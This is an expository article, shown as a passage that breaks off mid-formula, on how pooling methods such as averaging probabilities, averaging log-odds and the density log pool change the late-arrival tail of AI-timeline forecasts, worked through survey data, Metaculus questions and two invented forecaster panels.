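# How forecast-pooling methods change the late tail of AI timelines

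## What is combined when AI timelines are pooled

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than people do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys that asked experts for such forecasts, the earliest from 1972. Experts who answer the same question in the same year often differ by decades.

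Pooling means combining several forecasts into one. In *Opinion Pooling*, the philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) describe why someone might do this, for example to brief a policymaker on what a divided group of scientists thinks, or to revise their own opinion after learning that others disagree. They also hold that no single pooling method suits every occasion.

The choice of pooling method mostly affects the late tail of AI timelines. Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers to a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in two ways. Both pooled forecasts reached 50% in nearly the same year, but one rose more steeply, which leaves less probability for distant dates.

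### The arrival distribution and its late tail

An arrival distribution gives one forecaster's probabilities for every possible date at which a defined level of AI arrives, plus any probability that it never does. Forecasters often present it as cumulative probabilities. The cumulative probability for a date is the probability that the AI has arrived by then, so it never falls as the dates advance. The post-2050 probability is one minus the cumulative probability at the end of 2050, and it includes the probability that the AI never arrives. The late tail is the part of the distribution beyond some distant date.

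Forecasters often give late dates more probability than their reputations suggest. *Broad Timelines* (2026), a Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting advanced AI soon. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030. But the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, so he gives more than a 10% chance to arrival after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for a somewhat different threshold, has a median of 2038 and a middle 80% that runs from 3 to 100 years away.

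A published forecast may need some arithmetic before it yields a cumulative curve. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a two-part question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its standing panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

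Multiplying each of those figures by 80% removes the assumption and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. That leaves about a 60% chance that arrival comes after 2050 or never, although most readers will remember the year 2050. Linear interpolation puts the 50% point at 2057 or 2058. These figures are rough because the Institute took the median expert's answer to each part separately, so the product may not match any one person's view. The 20% remaining at 2100 covers arrival in 2101, arrival in 2500 and no arrival at all, and the answers give no way to separate these.

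An answer of "never" makes a cumulative curve level off below 100%. Survey researchers have handled such answers differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) let respondents choose "never". Of 170 people, 28 did so when asked for the year by which they would be 90% confident of high-level machine intelligence, and the results on the PT-AI conference site show that the averages exclude those answers. The published median for the 90% level, 2075, therefore describes only people who named a year. Counting "never" as later than every date could have moved the median later but not earlier. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did not offer a "never" option and treated any answer beyond 5,000 years as "never"; 15 of their 164 respondents gave at least one such answer.

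### From two or three answers to a curve

Hardly anyone who answers a survey gives a full probability curve. In the largest AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Some named the years at which they would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave their probabilities for three set years. To pool these answers at, say, 2050, an analyst has to fill in what lies between and beyond the stated points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the two kinds of respondent cannot be pooled together until each has a full curve.

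Analysts usually fill in the rest of each respondent's forecast with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve set by two numbers, a shape and a scale. They choose the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the respondent's three stated points, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps in probability. David Atkinson did much the same with published AI forecasts, fitting one gamma curve to each before pooling them.

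Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so fitting one to a forecaster who gives some weight to "never" treats that forecaster as certain that AI will come. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own curves and warn readers to keep it in mind when interpreting the far tails.

A curve with only two adjustable parameters also cannot generally pass through three arbitrary points. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fitted curve matched two of a respondent's points and badly missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, shrinking the tail beyond that date from 10% to 0.02%. This happens because the fitting method squares gaps in probability, so it penalizes a gap of a few points equally near 99% and near 50%, though near 99% the gap may reflect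 a very different belief. When Adamczewski refitted every respondent with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast barely changed. That is reassuring for the means and medians of probabilities he was computing, but less so for pooling methods that respond to ratios.

### Vertical and horizontal pooling

An analyst can combine cumulative curves in two directions on a chart with dates on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis. Vertical pooling fixes a date and combines the probabilities forecasters give for it. Horizontal pooling fixes a probability and combines the dates at which forecasters reach it. Suppose one forecaster reaches 50% in 2035 and another in 2065. A horizontal average puts the pooled 50% point at 2050. A vertical average at 2050 uses the probability each forecaster gives for that date; if these are 80% and 30%, the pooled probability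 is 55%.

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, write the two averages as follows, where k is the number of forecasters and F_i(x) is forecaster i's cumulative probability at date x.

- Vertical average at date x: [F_1(x) + … + F_k(x)] / k
- Horizontal average at probability α: [F_1⁻¹(α) + … + F_k⁻¹(α)] / k, where F_i⁻¹(α) is the date at which forecaster i reaches α

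Vertical and horizontal averages can look quite different. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two bell curves, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The curves describe the number of cases in an epidemic, but they could equally describe years. The horizontal average is a single bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The vertical average also has a mean of 110, but it has two humps and a standard deviation of about 12.7. The chance of a value above 130 works out at 1.2% for the vertical average and 0.4% for the horizontal one, so the direction of averaging alone changes the probability in this tail by a factor of about three.

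Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that averaging probabilities (vertical averaging) and averaging quantiles (horizontal averaging) always give the same mean, and that the horizontal average has the lower variance. Howerton and colleagues connect the choice to how one interprets disagreement among forecasts. Vertical averaging treats the forecasts as alternative possible futures and keeps the spread between them, whereas horizontal averaging treats that spread as noise around one underlying distribution and averages it out.

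The possibility of "never" is a problem for horizontal pooling but not for vertical pooling. A forecaster whose probability levels off at 80% still has a probability for every year, so vertical pooling works. But that probability never reaches 90%, so a horizontal average at 90% has no date to use for that forecaster. Taylor and Meng exclude curves with flat stretches from horizontal combining for a closely related reason, because one probability corresponds to many dates along a flat stretch. "Never" can still be ranked after all the dates, which is enough to take a median but not an average.

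Much of the philosophical literature covers only the vertical direction. Elkin and Pettigrew pool degrees of belief in propositions, and "AI arrives by 2050" is a proposition. They set aside the direct pooling of estimated quantities, such as two people's guesses at the distance from Bristol to Rotterdam. To get a pooled distance, they would pool the beliefs about each possible distance and compute the expected distance from the result. Arguments and axioms that support a method of pooling probabilities therefore do not automatically support averaging dates. Zhang and colleagues pooled in neither direction. They took the median of their respondents' gamma shapes and, separately, the median of the scales, and drew the curve that those two numbers define.

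### Odds and log-odds

Some vertical methods use odds or log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A post-2050 probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, and log-odds of ln(1/9) ≈ −2.20. Raising e to the power −2.20 gives back the odds, 0.111, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability, 0.111/1.111 ≈ 10%.

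Even odds are zero on the log-odds scale, and a probability and its complement differ only in sign, so 10% is −2.20 and 90% is +2.20. Averaging the log-odds of late arrival therefore gives the same pool as averaging the log-odds of early arrival. The scale spreads out extreme probabilities. A fall from 10% to 1% is only 9 percentage points, but it moves the log-odds by 2.40, slightly more than the 2.20 for the 40-point fall from 50% to 10%. When the gamma curve shrank the 10% tail of Adamczewski's respondent to 0.02%, the tail's log-odds went from −2.20 to about −8.5. A probability of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds.

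### Two invented panels

Two small, made-up panels of forecasters are used to compare the methods on the same numbers. Panel A has five forecasters who give only their probabilities that AI arrives after 2050 and after 2100. Four think arrival by 2050 is more likely than not, and the fifth strongly doubts it. Panel B has two forecasters who each give a full probability distribution over arrival dates. Each assumes a constant yearly arrival rate, so the chance that AI arrives in the next year, if it hasn't already arrived, is always the same. At a rate r, the probability that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r years. Here t is the number of years after 2026, so it is 24 for 2050 and 74 for 2100.

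| Forecaster | Post-2050 probability | Post-2100 probability |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3% | 0.5% |
| A2 | 10% | 2% |
| A3 | 20% | 8% |
| A4 | 40% | 25% |
| A5 | 90% | 80% |
| B1 (rate 0.1, average wait 10 years) | 9.1% | 0.06% |
| B2 (rate 0.01, average wait 100 years) | 78.7% | 47.7% |

Both forecasters in panel B assign no probability to "never", since their curves eventually reach 100%. In panel A, some, all or none of the post-2100 probability could be for "never".

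### Why the late tail matters

Some work is useful only if transformative AI does not arrive too soon. Ord's examples in the Forethought essay include founding a research field, finishing a doctorate and writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. He adds that timing is not the only consideration, since AI safety work may be more neglected now than it will be later, which favours doing some of it now. The same calculation applies over longer periods. If a project is worth V when AI has still not arrived at the end of 2050, and nothing otherwise, its expected value is V times the post-2050 probability, so doubling that probability doubles the project's expected value.

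Forecasters who look close together on early arrival can differ widely on the probability of late arrival. A1 to A4 put the probability of arrival by 2050 at between 60% and 97%, a ratio of 1.6, but their post-2050 probabilities run from 3% to 40%, a ratio of 13. How much a funder would value a slow project therefore depends heavily on which forecast the funder uses.

People who pool forecasts usually use one of five methods: averaging the probabilities, averaging the log-odds, taking the median, averaging the dates, or extremizing, which means pushing an already pooled probability further from 50%. Defenders of these methods disagree about whether forecasters are more like rival models or readers of the same evidence, and about whether to take forecasts of 0% and 100% at face value. They also disagree about which method has been more accurate, whether its record holds for distant dates,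 and whether a pool should aim for accuracy or serve a decision.

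## Averaging probabilities (the linear opinion pool)

The simplest of these methods is the vertical average of the forecasters' probabilities, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool, or linear pool. Elkin and Pettigrew trace it back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. It is the most common way to combine experts' distributions, according to Yu, Taylor and Meng in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*.

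Let S_i(t) be forecaster i's probability that AI has not arrived by date t, and let w_i be the weight that the analyst gives to that forecaster. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The pooled probability is

S(t) = w_1 S_1(t) + … + w_n S_n(t)

With equal weights, panel A's pooled post-2050 probability is (3 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 90)/5 = 32.6%, and its post-2100 probability is (0.5 + 2 + 8 + 25 + 80)/5 = 23.1%.

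### The case for averaging

Suppose one forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they give probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Suppose also that their forecast already uses all the available information, but nobody can tell whose forecast it is. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, points out that averaging the probabilities is then exactly right. In panel A, each of the five forecasters would have a one-in-five chance of being the good one. If it is A1, the probability of late arrival is 3%. Multiplying each forecaster's probability by one-fifth and adding the results gives 32.6%. If some forecasters seem more likely than others to be the good one, those likelihoods become the weights.

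Averaging probabilities also keeps their total at 100% when exactly one of several events must happen. In the essay's example, three experts consider three such events, and each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log-odds separately for each event gives 32.5% apiece, for a total of 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third. The probabilities in Panel A's linear pool also add up to 100%, with 67.4% for arrival by 2050, 9.5% for arrival between 2051 and 2100, and 23.1% for anything later, including never.

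One reader of the essay suggested rescaling the 32.5% figures to sum to 100%. The reply was that an event's pooled probability would then depend on which other events the analyst asked about. It would be 32.5% if the experts considered that event alone and 33.3% if they considered all three.

Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that turns this into a stronger argument. Suppose an analyst wants the pooled probability of each event to depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event, and wants to keep any probability on which all the forecasters agree. If the pooled probabilities must also be coherent, the analyst has to use a linear pool. Someone who wants to pool the post-2050 column of panel A without looking at the other column, and still get coherent probabilities, therefore has to use a linear pool.

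Averaged probabilities add up correctly only if every average uses the same forecasters with the same weights. Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets users skip some questions in a group, and it warns that its pooled answers may not sum to 100%, even when only one outcome can happen.

Defenders also like the fact that no single forecaster can move a linear pool by more than their own weight. With the other four members of panel A fixed, A5 could bring the pooled post-2050 probability down to 14.6% by answering 0%, or up to 34.6% by answering 100%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one careless answer close to 0% or 100% can drag an average of log-odds as far as you like. (People who average log-odds complain in return that the linear pool hardly distinguishes one very small probability from another.)

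### Why the tail gets fatter

A limit of 20 percentage points is less reassuring in the tail than when the pooled probability is near 50%, because in the tail 20 points may exceed everyone else's combined contribution. Without A5, panel A would put 18.3% of its probability after 2050 and 8.9% after 2100. Including A5 raises both figures by about 14 points. In the full pool, A5 contributes 18 of the 32.6 points after 2050 (55%) and 16 of the 23.1 points after 2100 (69%).

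This follows directly from the formula. No term in the sum can be negative, so for every forecaster i and every date t

S(t) ≥ w_i S_i(t)

A5 alone contributes 16% to the pooled post-2100 probability, so the pooled figure cannot fall below 16% however confident A1 to A4 become. At later dates, the other forecasters' terms shrink towards zero and the forecaster with the heaviest tail accounts for nearly all of the remaining probability. If A5's 80% after 2100 were all for "never", the pooled cumulative curve could not rise above 84%.

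Whether this is a fault depends on what A5 knows. A commenter on the essay gave an example where it plainly is. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a very good buy. A reply used the same numbers for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked in a database and found the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates alone don't distinguish the two cases. An analyst who gives A5 a fifth of the weight is in effect allowing a one-in-five chance that A5, like the tenth person in the virus example, has information the others lack.

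The spread of the pooled distribution shows the same thing in another way. If all the forecasters are sure that AI arrives eventually, and their variances are finite, then

pooled variance = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means

The second term is zero only when all the forecasters have the same mean. Panel B's forecasters have average waits of 10 and 100 years. With a constant arrival rate, the standard deviation equals the average wait, so their variances are 100 and 10,000, which average 5,050. The pooled mean is 55 years, which is 45 years from each forecaster's mean, and this adds 45² = 2,025. The total variance is 7,075, for a standard deviation of 84 years. B2's own uncertainty contributes more to that total than the disagreement does, but the disagreement adds 40% to the average variance.

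Panel B's linear pool puts 43.9% of its probability after 2050, 23.9% after 2100 and 6.8% more than 200 years away. B1 contributes only about one in a billion to that 6.8%. Averaging the two rates instead, to a constant 5.5% a year, would put 26.7% after 2050, 1.7% after 2100 and 0.002% more than 200 years away. The two forecasts are similar for the next few years, but their probabilities for after 2100 differ by a factor of 14.

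### The falling arrival rate

The pooled forecast starts at that same rate of 5.5% a year, the average of 10% and 1%, but the rate then changes. At any later date, the pooled rate is the average of the two forecasters' rates, each weighted by that forecaster's share of the pooled probability that AI has still not arrived.

| End of year | Pooled probability of no arrival yet | B2's share of it | Pooled yearly arrival rate |
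|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 2036 | 63.6% | 71% | 3.6% |
| 2050 | 43.9% | 90% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 23.9% | 99.9% | 1.0% |

Both forecasters assume a constant rate, so neither expects progress to slow down. The pooled rate still falls, because each year without AI is evidence for the forecaster with the lower rate.

Suppose one of the two rates is true and, in 2026, each is equally likely to be the true one. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2050, applying Bayes' rule to the forecasters' post-2050 probabilities raises the probability that B2 is right from 50% to 78.7/(9.1 + 78.7), or 90%. The expected yearly rate is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%, which matches the table. Under this assumption, the pooled rate falls because the 2026 forecast already includes the update people should make if AI has not arrived.

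Elkin and Pettigrew give the general result, which Raiffa proved in 1968. If P(E) and Q(E) are the probabilities that two forecasters gave to some evidence E before anyone saw it, and the first forecaster had weight λ, then after E that forecaster's weight must become

λ′ = λP(E) / [λP(E) + (1 − λ)Q(E)]

An analyst who forgets to change the weights gets a different answer. Panel B's 2026 pool implies that if AI has not arrived by the end of 2050, there is a 54% chance (23.9 divided by 43.9) that it will not arrive by the end of 2100 either. But if someone polls the same two forecasters again at the end of 2050 and weights them equally, the pooled probability is only 31%.

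Many theorists count this against the linear pool. They want a property called external Bayesianity, under which pooling the forecasts and then updating on evidence gives the same result as updating each forecast and then pooling. Linear pools with fixed weights lack it unless one forecaster has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew are not convinced it is desirable. They imagine two equally expert people at a horse race, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks this very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record, so it seems natural to give him more weight when pooling their views on today's race.

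The argument is persuasive for panel B if one of the two rates is true. It is weaker if B1's and B2's rates are noisy guesses at a true rate between 1% and 10%. If the true rate were 5.5%, the linear pool's post-2100 probability would be 14 times too high. The forecasters might also object, since both think that a year without AI reveals nothing about the year after, but under the pooled forecast it is informative. Elkin and Pettigrew note that linear pools very rarely preserve such shared judgements of independence.

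### The underconfidence objection

The main objection to the linear pool is that averaging two different calibrated distributions always produces an uncalibrated one. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) cites a proof of this by Hora (2004). Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that the same problem affects forecasts of yes-or-no events. The pooled forecast is underconfident, which for yes-or-no events means its probabilities are too close to 50%.

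For example, suppose two people forecast whether each of many technologies will arrive late. One is well informed and calibrated, and gives late arrival a 10% probability for half the technologies and 90% for the other half. The other knows only that half of all technologies arrive late and answers 50% every time, which is also calibrated. When the informed forecaster answers 10%, the linear pool gives 30%, which is three times too high because only 10% of those technologies arrive late.

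When the informed forecaster answers 90%, the pool gives 70%, which is too low. So underconfidence inflates the post-2050 probability only when late arrival is the less likely outcome. It would make panel A's 32.6% too high and a pooled figure of 60% too low. In a distribution over all dates, very early and very late arrival are both unlikely, so both tails are too fat.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) works out the size of the error, which grows in proportion to the disagreement. The Brier score makes this easy to follow. It is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the example, a forecaster who says 10% expects an average score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and one who says 50% expects 0.25, so the average is 0.17. Disagreement, measured as the average squared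 distance of the forecasts from the pooled 30%, is 0.04. It has two effects:

- The score that the pooled probability implies for itself rises by 0.04, to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- The score that the pooled probability actually earns falls by 0.04, to 0.13.

The pooled forecast is therefore better than its stated uncertainty suggests, and the gap is exactly twice the disagreement. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, warns that seeking out panelists with diverse views may improve a single best guess while making the pooled distribution worse, because their disagreement spreads it out.

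Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the averaged probability through a further curve to correct its calibration. Analysts normally fit that curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, but there is no record of past arrivals of human-level AI. Averaging dates instead would not remove the underconfidence. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* finds that averaging the quantiles of calibrated forecasts also gives an underconfident result, though less so under the paper's scoring rule.

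Defenders of the linear pool can reply that these objections depend on the individual forecasts being calibrated. If forecasters are overconfident, so that their distributions are too narrow, the extra width helps. Yu and colleagues say that averaging probabilities may do better than averaging dates in this situation.

The Brier arithmetic strengthens the reply because it limits how much calibrated forecasters can disagree. Panel A's members expect an average score of 0.122 on the post-2050 question, and their disagreement is 0.098. If they were all calibrated and disagreed this much on question after question, the pooled forecast would average 0.122 − 0.098 = 0.024. But a forecast of 32.6% can never score below 0.326² = 0.106, even if AI arrives by 2050. So five people who regularly disagreed this much could not all be calibrated. One question cannot show that any of the five is badly calibrated,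 but the theorem's assumption becomes harder to believe as disagreement grows, which is also when the linear pool's tail is fattest compared with the typical forecaster's.

### How Metaculus pools dates

Metaculus is a large working example. On a date question, each user builds a probability distribution from up to five smooth curves. If the question's range is open at the top, the user can also put some probability beyond the last date. Metaculus then combines the users' forecasts into its Community Prediction.

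For date questions, Metaculus takes a weighted average of users' whole distributions, which is a linear pool in which newer forecasts count for more. The "median" people quote for such a question is the date at which the pooled curve reaches 50%, which need not be the middle user's date. The Metaculus FAQ can mislead readers because it introduces the Community Prediction as a recency-weighted median of users' forecasts. It later says that questions display "a median or a weighted aggregate" according to their type, and the median is for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the Community Prediction as a time-weighted aggregation of all individual forecasts.

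The recency weights can strongly favor new forecasts. Metaculus has numbered the active forecasts from oldest to newest and weighted forecast n in proportion to e^√n. With 1,741 active forecasts, the newest would get about 1.2% of the total weight, roughly 20 times an equal share, and the newest 56 together would get about half.

That is the number of forecasters shown in an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the site's main question on the date of AGI. The table compares that copy with ones from December 2024 and February 2025.

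| Copy from | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | After 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 2.7% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1.7% |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 1.4% |

The median has moved little since then. It was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in Metaculus's own list of AGI questions in July 2026. The median is a poor guide to the far tail. Between February and August 2025, the median got later by more than two years, while the probability of dates after 2199 fell.

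The August 2025 quartiles show the falling arrival rate of a linear pool. They imply a rate of about 8.8% a year between November 2027 and July 2032, 7.4% from then until December 2041, and an average of 1.8% from then until the end of 2199. A single forecaster who was unsure about the rate could produce the same pattern, so this alone does not prove that the users disagree. The quartiles do not give the post-2050 probability directly, but if the pooled rate falls steadily, it must lie between 13% (if the rate stayed at 7.4% through the 2040s) and 21% (if the rate dropped to 1.8% immediately after December 2041).

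The tail is more striking on an easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In July 2025 the pooled forecast gave a 75% chance of arrival by May 2030 and a 1.5% chance of arrival after 2200. If the arrival rate between the median, in May 2027, and May 2030 had continued unchanged, the probability after 2200 would have been less than one in a quadrillion. An average can show 1.5% after 2200 because of a small group of doubters, whereas a date-by-date median could show it only if users with half the total weight each put at least that much there.

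Some of the probability at distant dates comes from a Metaculus rule. According to the site's *Scores FAQ*, it adds a uniform distribution of height 0.01 to every user's density to prevent extreme scores. If the site treats a question's range as one unit long, this adds about one percentage point spread over the whole range, far too little to explain a post-2050 probability of 13% or more. The added distribution does not seem to explain the probability beyond the range either. In July 2025 the weakly general AI question still showed 0.1% for arrival before March 2020, which every user knew had not happened, but it showed 1.5% for arrival after 2200. On the main AGI question, users with 2% of the weight could supply the entire 1.4% after 2199 if they gave a 70% chance to arrival after that date or never.

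## Averaging log-odds (the geometric mean of odds)

In a linear pool, a few doubters can supply almost all of the probability at distant dates. Averaging log-odds reduces their influence on the tail, but it gives the same kind of influence to forecasters who are nearly certain that AI will come early.

The analyst takes the weighted average of the forecasters' log-odds and converts it back to a probability. With the same symbols as for the linear pool, the pooled probability S(t) that AI has not arrived by date t satisfies

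ln[S(t)/(1 − S(t))] = w_1 ln[S_1(t)/(1 − S_1(t))] + … + w_n ln[S_n(t)/(1 − S_n(t))]

Averaging logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers and taking a root. With equal weights, the pooled odds are therefore the geometric mean of the n forecasters' odds, which is the nth root of their product.

Panel A's post-2050 probabilities of 3%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90% have log-odds of −3.48, −2.20, −1.39, −0.41 and +2.20. A2 and A5 cancel. The average is −1.05, or odds of 0.349 and a probability of 25.9%. The same steps give 9.4% after 2100. The linear pool gave 32.6% and 23.1%, so averaging log-odds instead lowers the post-2050 probability by about a fifth and the post-2100 probability by about three-fifths.

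### The case for taking confident forecasts seriously

Suppose one forecaster gives late arrival a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. The linear pool is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 9.1%. If the second forecaster says 0.01% instead, the linear pool falls only to 25.0%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, argue that this sensitivity makes sense if the forecasters are calibrated, because a calibrated forecaster needs strong evidence to say 0.1%. On a question with two answers, they treat a forecast of 50% as no evidence either way. Averaging the log-odds of these two forecasts gives about 3%, which they find more sensible than the linear pool's 25%. (They also cite the method's performance on real forecasts and its tie to the logarithmic scoring rule.)

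Log-odds are also a natural scale for evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from a person's log-odds, and stronger evidence moves them further. If all the forecasters started from the same prior, averaging their log-odds keeps that prior and averages the strength of their evidence.

But a very small probability need not come from strong evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts forecast the result of 20 coin flips. One thinks the coin is fair and gives each sequence about one chance in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert's probability for that sequence is far less extreme, even though only the second expert claims to know something unusual about the coin. The linear pool gives the sequence 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives it 0.03%.

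B1's probability of 0.06% for arrival after 2100 is open to the same doubt. B1 assumes a 10% yearly arrival rate and applies it for 74 years, which requires no knowledge of the second half of the century. The number deserves its influence on the pool if B1 has good reason to rule out a low rate, but not if B1 chose a constant rate for convenience.

### How far one forecaster can move the pool

The table changes one member of panel A at a time and recomputes the pooled post-2050 probability.

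| Change to panel A | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| A1 moves from 3% to 0.03% | 32.0% | 12.1% |
| A1 moves from 3% to 0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| A5 moves from 90% to 99% | 34.4% | 36.0% |
| A5 moves from 90% to 99.9% | 34.6% | 47.2% |
| A5 moves from 90% to 100% | 34.6% | 100% |

When A1 moves from 3% to 0.03%, A1's odds fall by a factor of 103. The pooled odds fall by the fifth root of 103, or about 2.5, enough to halve the pooled probability. When A5 moves from 90% to 99%, A5's odds rise by a factor of 11 and the pooled odds by a factor of 1.6. The late tail therefore depends as much on exactly how confident the early forecasters are as on how doubtful the late ones are.

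This is uncomfortable because people may have little basis for choosing between very small probabilities. A1 might have no clear reason to say 3% rather than 0.3%, but saying 0.3% would lower the pooled probability from 25.9% to 18.0%.

Curve fitting can cause the same problem without any forecaster changing their mind. If a fit shrank A2's post-2050 probability from 10% to 0.02%, as happened to the tail of Adamczewski's respondent, the geometric mean of odds would fall to 9.0%, while the linear pool would fall only to 30.6%.

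A single forecast of 0% or 100% decides the result. A forecast of 0% means odds of zero, which make the whole product zero whatever the other forecasts are. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, point out that geometric pooling gives no result when every possibility gets a zero from at least one forecaster. This would happen in Panel A if A1 gave late arrival 0% and A5 gave it 100%.

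The same veto applies to "never". In a linear pool, A5's doubts could cap the cumulative curve at 84%, but averaging log-odds removes that cap if even one forecaster is certain that AI arrives eventually. Every gamma curve approaches 100%, so including a single fitted one reduces the pooled probability of "never" to zero, even if the respondent it was fitted to had doubts.

### External Bayesianity

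The main theoretical argument for averaging log-odds is external Bayesianity, meaning that the analyst gets the same answer whether they pool the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Linear pools with fixed weights lack this property.

A2 gives late arrival a 10% chance, and A5 gives it 90%. Suppose AI progress stalls for several years, and both think such a stall is four times as likely if AI arrives after 2050 as it is if AI arrives sooner. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds of late arrival by 4.

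- Pooling first: the odds are 1/9 and 9, with a geometric mean of 1. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4, or 80%.
- Updating first: the odds become 4/9 and 36, with a geometric mean of 4, which is again 80%.

If the analyst uses a linear pool before updating, the average of 10% and 90% is also 50%, which updates to 80%. If the forecasters update first, their probabilities become 30.8% and 97.3%, which average 64%. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result in either order because updating multiplies both forecasters' odds by 4, which also multiplies their geometric mean by 4 as long as the weights add up to 1.

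Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak show how a group can lose money when the order matters. In their example, a company's board is split into two equal camps. One camp gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other reverses these figures. Both camps consider the factories' outcomes independent, so both put the chance that exactly one succeeds at 5/9.

The board bets according to its average probabilities. It pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds, because 5/9 of $37,000 is more than $20,000. A year later the anvil factory fails. The board's average probability that the balloon factory will also fail is 1/2, so it pays $18,000 for a second bet that returns $37,000 if it does. Exactly one of the two bets will pay, so the board has spent $38,000 to get back $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded instead, a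 second bet that the balloon factory would also succeed would have produced the same loss.

Geometric pooling protects the board by leading it to decline the first bet. Taking the geometric mean of the camps' probabilities for each of the four combinations of success and failure, then rescaling, gives each combination a probability of 1/4. The pooled chance that exactly one factory succeeds is therefore 1/2, even though every member of the board believed it was 5/9.

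Russell and colleagues prove that this drawback is hard to avoid. For two people, any rule that treats them alike and gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling must sometimes override a probability on which they agree. More generally, they derive from earlier theorems that a rule with this updating property cannot pool each proposition without regard to the forecasters' other probabilities unless it copies one forecaster. The linear pool pools each proposition separately, which its defenders count among its main attractions, so choosing between the two families partly means choosing between these properties.

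### The density log pool

For a quantity such as an arrival date, Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, only one pooling formula is externally Bayesian. It applies to probability densities. A forecaster's density f_i(t) is roughly the probability per year that they give to arrival around date t. The pooled density is

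f(t) = f_1(t)^w_1 × … × f_n(t)^w_n / C

where C is the total area under the numerator, so that the pooled probabilities add up to 100%. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, took up the wider class of externally Bayesian methods and the conditions that lead to this geometric form.

This density log pool is easy to confuse with averaging log-odds date by date, because the two methods coincide when a question has only two possible answers. They differ once there are many possible dates. On panel B the density log pool has a simple solution. The two densities are

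f_1(t) = 0.1 e^(−0.1t) and f_2(t) = 0.01 e^(−0.01t)

and their geometric mean is

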